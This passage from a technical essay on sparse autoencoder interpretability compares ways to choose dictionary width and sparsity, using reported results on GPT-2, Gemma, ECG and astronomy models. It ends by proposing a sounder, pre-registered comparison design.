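Here x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. In Plascencia's synthetic tests, SAEs scored almost perfectly on reconstruction without recovering the true dictionary.

Loss recovered measures how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions. Let L be the model's usual prediction loss, L_SAE its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_abl its loss when the activation is ablated, meaning that its information is removed altogether. Then

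loss recovered = (L_abl − L_SAE) / (L_abl − L)

Researchers ablate an activation by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average, and the score depends on which they choose. Suppose a model's usual loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.2. If zero ablation raises the loss to 13, the SAE recovers 98%. If mean ablation raises it only to 8, the same SAE recovers 96%.

Circuit faithfulness applies to a circuit, a selected set of parts that is supposed to explain one behaviour. Let m measure the behaviour, for instance by how much the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one:

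circuit faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The whole model gives m(M), ablating everything outside the circuit gives m(C), and ablating all the parts gives m(∅). If these are 10, 8 and 2, the circuit's faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. The score can exceed 100%, because ablating parts that work against a behaviour makes it stronger. A researcher who chose the circuit with the highest score could therefore leave out something important.

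### The curves that the five views predict

The views make predictions about different scores:

| View | What to plot | Expected curve as the setting grows |
|---|---|---|
| A large enough dictionary finds the true units | Variance explained or loss recovered | Rises, then levels off once every feature has a latent |
| The task sets the grain | Performance on each task | Peaks at different widths for different tasks |
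| The shortest description sets the grain | Bits needed at a fixed error | Falls, then rises |
| One dictionary holds several grains | Performance on general and specific concepts | No ordinary SAE is best at both, but a nested one is good at both |
| The weights set the grain | Live subcomponents and loss recovered | Both stay level once there are enough subcomponents |

Choosing the dictionary size with the highest variance explained is unlikely to tell us much about the right grain. A larger dictionary can always contain a smaller one and leave its other latents inactive, so at a fixed L0, the best achievable reconstruction of the training data can't get worse as the dictionary grows. Unless something goes wrong in training, the highest score will belong to the largest dictionary the researcher happened to train.

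A curve that rises more and more slowly doesn't help much in choosing the grain either, since both splitting features and discovering increasingly rare ones can produce it.

### Eight dictionaries for GPT-2

Leask and colleagues published scores for the eight GPT-2 SAEs they used in their stitching experiments:

| Latents | L0 | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Loss recovered (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
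| 768 | 35.2 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Neither score has a peak. With mean ablation, the first doubling of dictionary size adds 3.9 percentage points and the last adds 0.3, but the largest dictionary still scores highest.

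With a threshold of 94% under mean ablation, we would choose 6,144 latents. With a threshold of 96%, we would choose 24,576. Under zero ablation, the same two thresholds give 1,536 and 6,144. Raising the threshold by two points makes the dictionary four times as large, and so does switching from zero to mean ablation. We also can't carry a threshold over from one model to another. In the same results, a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents recovers 98.0% under mean ablation, more than any of the GPT-2 dictionaries.

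The bend is just as hard to locate. A common method is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and take the point on the curve farthest above that line. For mean ablation, this puts the bend at 3,072 latents if we plot width on a logarithmic scale, and at 12,288 on a linear one. If Leask and colleagues had stopped at 24,576 latents, the bend on the linear scale would have been at 6,144.

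Given a budget, we would always choose the largest dictionary that fits within it. Counting bits doesn't help here, because these SAEs differ in reconstruction error. By Ayonrinde and colleagues' simple formula, with 7 bits per value, the description grows from about 584 to 1,035 bits per token as the squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.14.

Some of the early improvement may come from having more active latents rather than a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity coefficient for all eight SAEs, and L0 rose from 35.2 to 43.8 between 768 and 6,144 latents. From 3,072 latents upwards, L0 stays between 42.4 and 43.9, so the comparison is cleaner. But with only one SAE of each size, we can't tell whether the last gain of 0.3 points is larger than the difference between two training runs.

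### A curve that falls

In a different experiment, the narrowest dictionary had the best reconstruction. Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, compared six models trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The benchmark used five dictionary sizes at five depths in each model, with three random seeds, for a total of 450 SAEs. All of them kept an average of 96 latents active. These are the averages on validation recordings:

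| Latents | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.968 | 1.9% |
| 3,072 | 0.953 | 4.2% |
| 6,144 | 0.949 | 12.7% |
| 12,288 | 0.947 | 33.8% |
| 24,576 | 0.948 | 60.4% |

The smallest dictionary now scores highest. But a dictionary of 24,576 latents could include all 768 latents of the smallest one, so the decline must come from training or from poorer performance on new recordings. Every SAE was trained for 8,000 steps, which may have been too few for the wide ones. When Duan and Qiu repeated the experiment on a second collection of 100,000 ECGs, variance explained hardly changed with width, falling from 0.973 to 0.970. The share of dead latents still rose from 3.2% to 63.6%.

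The dead latents in the largest dictionary don't show that 768 latents were enough. Although 60.4% of its latents were dead, about 9,700 were live, compared with about 750 in the smallest dictionary. Some of the dead ones may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the 3,325 validation recordings.

Before the experiment, Duan and Qiu decided that an acceptable SAE should explain at least 90% of the variance and have fewer than 20% dead latents. The averages for the first collection meet this standard up to 6,144 latents, while those for the second meet it only up to 3,072. Setting a standard in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it to suit the results, but it doesn't ensure that the largest acceptable size will be the same on new data.

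### Counting the latents that affect the output

We could count how many of a dictionary's latents affect the model's output, instead of measuring how much the whole dictionary preserves. Sarkar and Deka did this in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs of seven widths and similar L0. They estimated each latent's effect with attribution patching, which multiplies the latent's value by the slope of the output change with respect to that value, then averages the absolute value of the product over inputs. This is much faster than silencing latents one at a time. On a sample of 1,000 latents, its ranking correlated at 0.84 with the ranking from actual interventions.

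A latent counted as causally active if its average effect exceeded a threshold:

| Latents | Causally active |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

The number of latents grew 64-fold from the narrowest dictionary to the widest. The number that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number of causally active latents grew only 4.35-fold. Sarkar and Deka conclude that most of the additional latents describe the activations but have little influence on the output, and that the number of causally active latents is approaching a limit set by the layer.

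The causal count depends heavily on the threshold, so we can't rely on it levelling off to tell us when to stop widening the dictionary. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that exactly 2% of the latents in the narrowest dictionary would pass, which gives the figure of 328, and then kept it fixed. With a threshold ten times lower, the causal count grew 21.4-fold, faster than the number of firing latents. They had specified in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of five thresholds, but it did for only three. An appendix reports 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth for thresholds from a quarter of the original to four times it, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth that the main test found at 0.3 times the original.

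The estimate of the limit is also very uncertain. It comes from fitting a two-parameter curve to the four widest dictionaries, using effects measured on 200 prompts. The best estimate is 1,990 causally active latents, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130. The lower end is well below the 1,427 that the widest dictionary already has.

Splitting could produce much of the pattern by itself. In the earlier example, splitting the dog latent into 100 breed latents cuts the average effect of each latent on "leash" from 2 to 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the causal count would fall from one to zero, although the network still computes the same thing. Sarkar and Deka suggest that splitting caused the dip at 65,536 latents, but they hadn't saved the decoder weights needed to check this directly.

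They also replaced the encoder of the narrowest SAE with a random one and kept its decoder. Nearly all the latents then fired, and the number of causally active latents rose from 328 to 3,040. A researcher who picked the dictionary with the most causally active latents would therefore have picked one whose latents fire on arbitrary inputs.

When Sarkar and Deka used the standard Gemma Scope SAEs without matching L0, the causal count reached 28,801, about 20 times the count with matched L0. They attribute the difference to more latents firing on each token in the wider SAEs, so a sweep over width that doesn't hold L0 fixed could mostly be measuring the effect of L0.

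### Looking for the right L0

Matching L0 helps only if the shared value is reasonable. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value for a given dictionary and dataset, and that an SAE whose L0 is too low mixes correlated features, much as an SAE with too few latents does.

The researchers generated data from 50 known features at right angles to one another, with an average of 11 present in each input. SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features together, and with an L0 of 5, every latent did. The researchers then built an SAE with the true features as its dictionary and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0. So when L0 is too low, choosing the dictionary with the best reconstruction means rejecting the correct one.

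In a real model nobody knows how many features are present, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. They subtract the decoder's constant term from each activation in a batch, then take the dot product of the result with each latent's decoder direction. They sort all the dot products from highest to lowest and take the one at position n × b, where b is the number of activations in the batch. The researcher sets n well above any plausible L0, so the selected value should come from a latent whose feature is absent.

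If each latent matches a single feature, this number should be close to zero, because most features have nothing to do with a given input. A mixed latent contains pieces of many features, so it overlaps with more inputs and the number is larger. On the synthetic data, the number was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which also increases when latents share features, was also lowest there.

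In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the measure rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked at around the same L0. This agreement makes the bend more convincing than the one in the GPT-2 curve, which we have no second measure to check against. The researchers conclude that SAEs are commonly too sparse, because most public SAEs for which they found an L0 had one below 100.

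The method is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding an exact value. In layer 5 of Gemma, the curve was almost flat above the bend, and its lowest point lay somewhere in that flat region. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit the whole dictionary. The experiments on language models used only one width. A narrow dictionary that leaves out rare features might need a lower L0 than a wide one that includes them.

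Other criteria may favour a different L0. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, fewer latents reappeared across training runs.

### What a certificate guarantees

A score on a sample of text might not hold for text in general. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate that accounts for this. They run a language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of one layer's activations, and use the result to calculate an upper limit on the original model's average loss. With high probability,

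original loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average change in loss + Δη + sampling margin

The first two terms on the right come from held-out text. To find η, the researchers list all the latents that activate on separate calibration text, then measure how often a held-out passage needs a latent that isn't on the list. Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss. The sampling margin shrinks as the amount of held-out text grows.

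The certificate is informative if this limit is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For GPT-2 small, with 10,000 held-out passages, the limit was 8.28 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing. Measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter limit, but going through the SAE tests whether its reconstruction preserves enough information to give a useful one.

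This test does rule out the largest lookup table, which has one latent for every possible passage. Almost every new passage would need a latent that was never active on the calibration text, so η would be close to 1. For GPT-2, Δη alone would then be about 15.6 bits, and adding the loss would push the limit above the loss from uniform guessing.

Less extreme splitting can pass if the calibration text is long enough for the narrow latents to appear. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama-3-8B, η fell from 0.247 to 0.003 when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal increased the calibration text from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens. They also give a stricter version of the certificate, which adds a penalty based on the number of ways to choose the listed latents from the whole dictionary. If every latent is listed, there is only one way to choose them, so the penalty is zero at any dictionary width.

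The certificate also sets a low bar. An SAE at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B passed with enough held-out text, even though replacing the activations with its reconstructions left the model's top prediction unchanged on only 36% of tokens. An SAE at layer 4 could not have passed with any amount of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and do not extend it to the meaning or causal role of individual latents. Their certificate could therefore be used to reject a poor dictionary, but it gives little reason to prefer one passing width to another.

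### How much the random seed matters

Even a score based on interventions can be too noisy to choose between widths. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies AION-1, a model trained on astronomical images, spectra and catalogue data. One of its inputs is a map that marks which pixels belong to which object. When Kendiukhov moved this map by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically fell by 79%.

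Kendiukhov then tried to reverse the error by adding a direction to the model's internal activations. His score, recovery, has the same form as circuit faithfulness. It is 0 if the brightness estimate stays at its value for the displaced map and 1 if it returns to its value for the correct map. He built the directions by combining the latents that responded most to a correct map, using 15 SAEs with 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 latents and 16, 32 or 64 active at a time. He gave every direction the same length and fixed the strength of the intervention in advance.

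| Source of the direction | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| 15 SAEs | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference between average activations for correct and displaced maps | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1% to 73.4% |

The SAEs always did better than a random direction, so their latents contained relevant information. But 13 of the 15 did worse than the simple difference between averages.

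Three SAEs with 2,048 latents, 32 of them active, differed only in random seed and recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. This 18.4-point spread is larger than the gap between the median SAE's score and the score for the difference between averages. A researcher who trained only one seed at each width could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of width.

The SAE with the best reconstruction also didn't give the best control. It explained 97.7% of the variance and had a recovery of 53.5%. The SAE with the highest recovery explained only 93.3%, and 10.5% of its latents were alive. We would choose this SAE, which had 32,768 latents with 16 active, if we went by recovery alone. But Kendiukhov trained only one SAE with those settings, so it might not rank first with a different seed.

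These results come from one intervention on one astronomical model, and the choice of seed may matter less elsewhere. In Duan and Qiu's ECG study, individual latents also varied a lot between seeds, but the regions of activation space covered by the most active latents overlapped by 70% to 78% on the larger dataset. A score that depends on a few selected latents, like Kendiukhov's, may therefore vary more between seeds than one that depends on the whole dictionary.

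### Designing a sounder comparison

A researcher comparing widths should first check that differences in score don't come from sparsity or training time. Using the same L0 for every width helps, but that value may suit some widths better than others. It is safer to train each width at several values of L0 and see whether the ranking changes. Training should also continue until the scores stop improving, since a fixed number of steps may leave the wide dictionaries undertrained.

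The number of seeds needed depends on how small a difference matters. The three recovery scores from Kendiukhov's narrowest SAEs have a standard deviation of about 10 points. With three seeds per width, two widths would have to differ by about 17 points for the difference to exceed twice its standard error. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about nine seeds per width. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the variation, and these came from the setting where the seeds disagreed most, but the calculation shows why one seed isn't enough.

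The score itself should measure how well an explanation predicts the results of interventions on text that nobody used to develop it. For the widths to be comparable, the interventions must not depend on the dictionary. For example, we could change the dog in each text to a cat and record how much the model's score for a word changes:

prediction score = 1 − Σ(actual change − predicted change)² / Σ(actual change)²

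In the earlier example with 100 breeds, an explanation with a single dog latent correctly predicts a drop of 2 for "leash" every time and scores 1. For "sled", the actual drop is 3 for huskies and 0 for other breeds, so the explanation's best constant prediction is a drop of 0.03, which scores only 0.01. An explanation with a latent for each breed scores 1 for both words.

The comparison should also include simple alternatives, such as the difference between averages, and at least one deliberately bad dictionary. If an SAE with a random encoder scores better than a trained one, as it did in Sarkar and Deka's causal count, the score isn't suitable for choosing a dictionary.

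Finally, the researcher has to fix the selection rule before seeing the results. Statisticians often choose the simplest option whose score is within one standard error of the best. On a curve that keeps rising, this choice depends on how precisely we measure the scores. If the GPT-2 scores for mean ablation had a standard error of 1 point, we would choose 24,576 latents. With a standard error of 0.5 points we would choose 49,152, and with 0.1 points we would choose 98,304. Adding more seeds would reduce the standard error and so lead us to a finer dictionary, even though we had learned nothing new about how GPT-2 works.

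A researcher does better to decide in advance how much loss of accuracy the intended use can tolerate, then choose the smallest dictionary whose score is within that margin of the best. The list of widths must also be fixed in advance, because adding a larger dictionary can raise the best score and therefore the cutoff. This procedure gives a definite, reproducible answer, but one that depends on the intended use as well as the network.

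### Results that would favour each view

A plateau in loss recovered is not enough to show that a large enough dictionary finds the true units. As dictionaries grew, the number of live latents would also have to level off, and dictionaries trained from different seeds would have to agree on more of them. The explanations should predict the effects of interventions better until the number of live latents levels off, and then stop improving. If the seeds kept disagreeing while the scores levelled off, the dictionaries would probably be describing the same information in different ways.

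The pragmatic view would have the strongest support if the best width varied by task, outscored the other widths by more than the variation between seeds, and remained the best on new text. If one width were within the acceptable margin on every task, choosing the width by task would still work but would make little difference.

The case for using description length to choose the grain would be stronger if the dictionary with the shortest description at a fixed error limit also best predicted the effects of interventions. The width chosen this way should also stay roughly the same over a range of error limits, because otherwise the researcher would be choosing the grain by choosing the limit.

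A nested dictionary should match the best separate SAE at each level, predicting the effects of "dog" and "husky" as well as SAEs trained at the width that suits each concept. It would have to do this at the same L0 and with several sets of prefix sizes.

Bushnaq and colleagues have already supported the weight-based view by showing that the number of live subcomponents barely changes when more are available. The evidence would be stronger if the number also stayed about the same when they varied the penalties, and if they ran longer adversarial searches and no longer found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal ruins the output.

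Several of these results could occur together, since a nested dictionary might be best for most tasks even if some tasks had a clear best width. It might also turn out that no dictionary of any width predicts interventions better than a simple difference between averages. In that case, the comparison would give researchers no reason to use a dictionary for those interventions, and the dictionary's grain would not matter.
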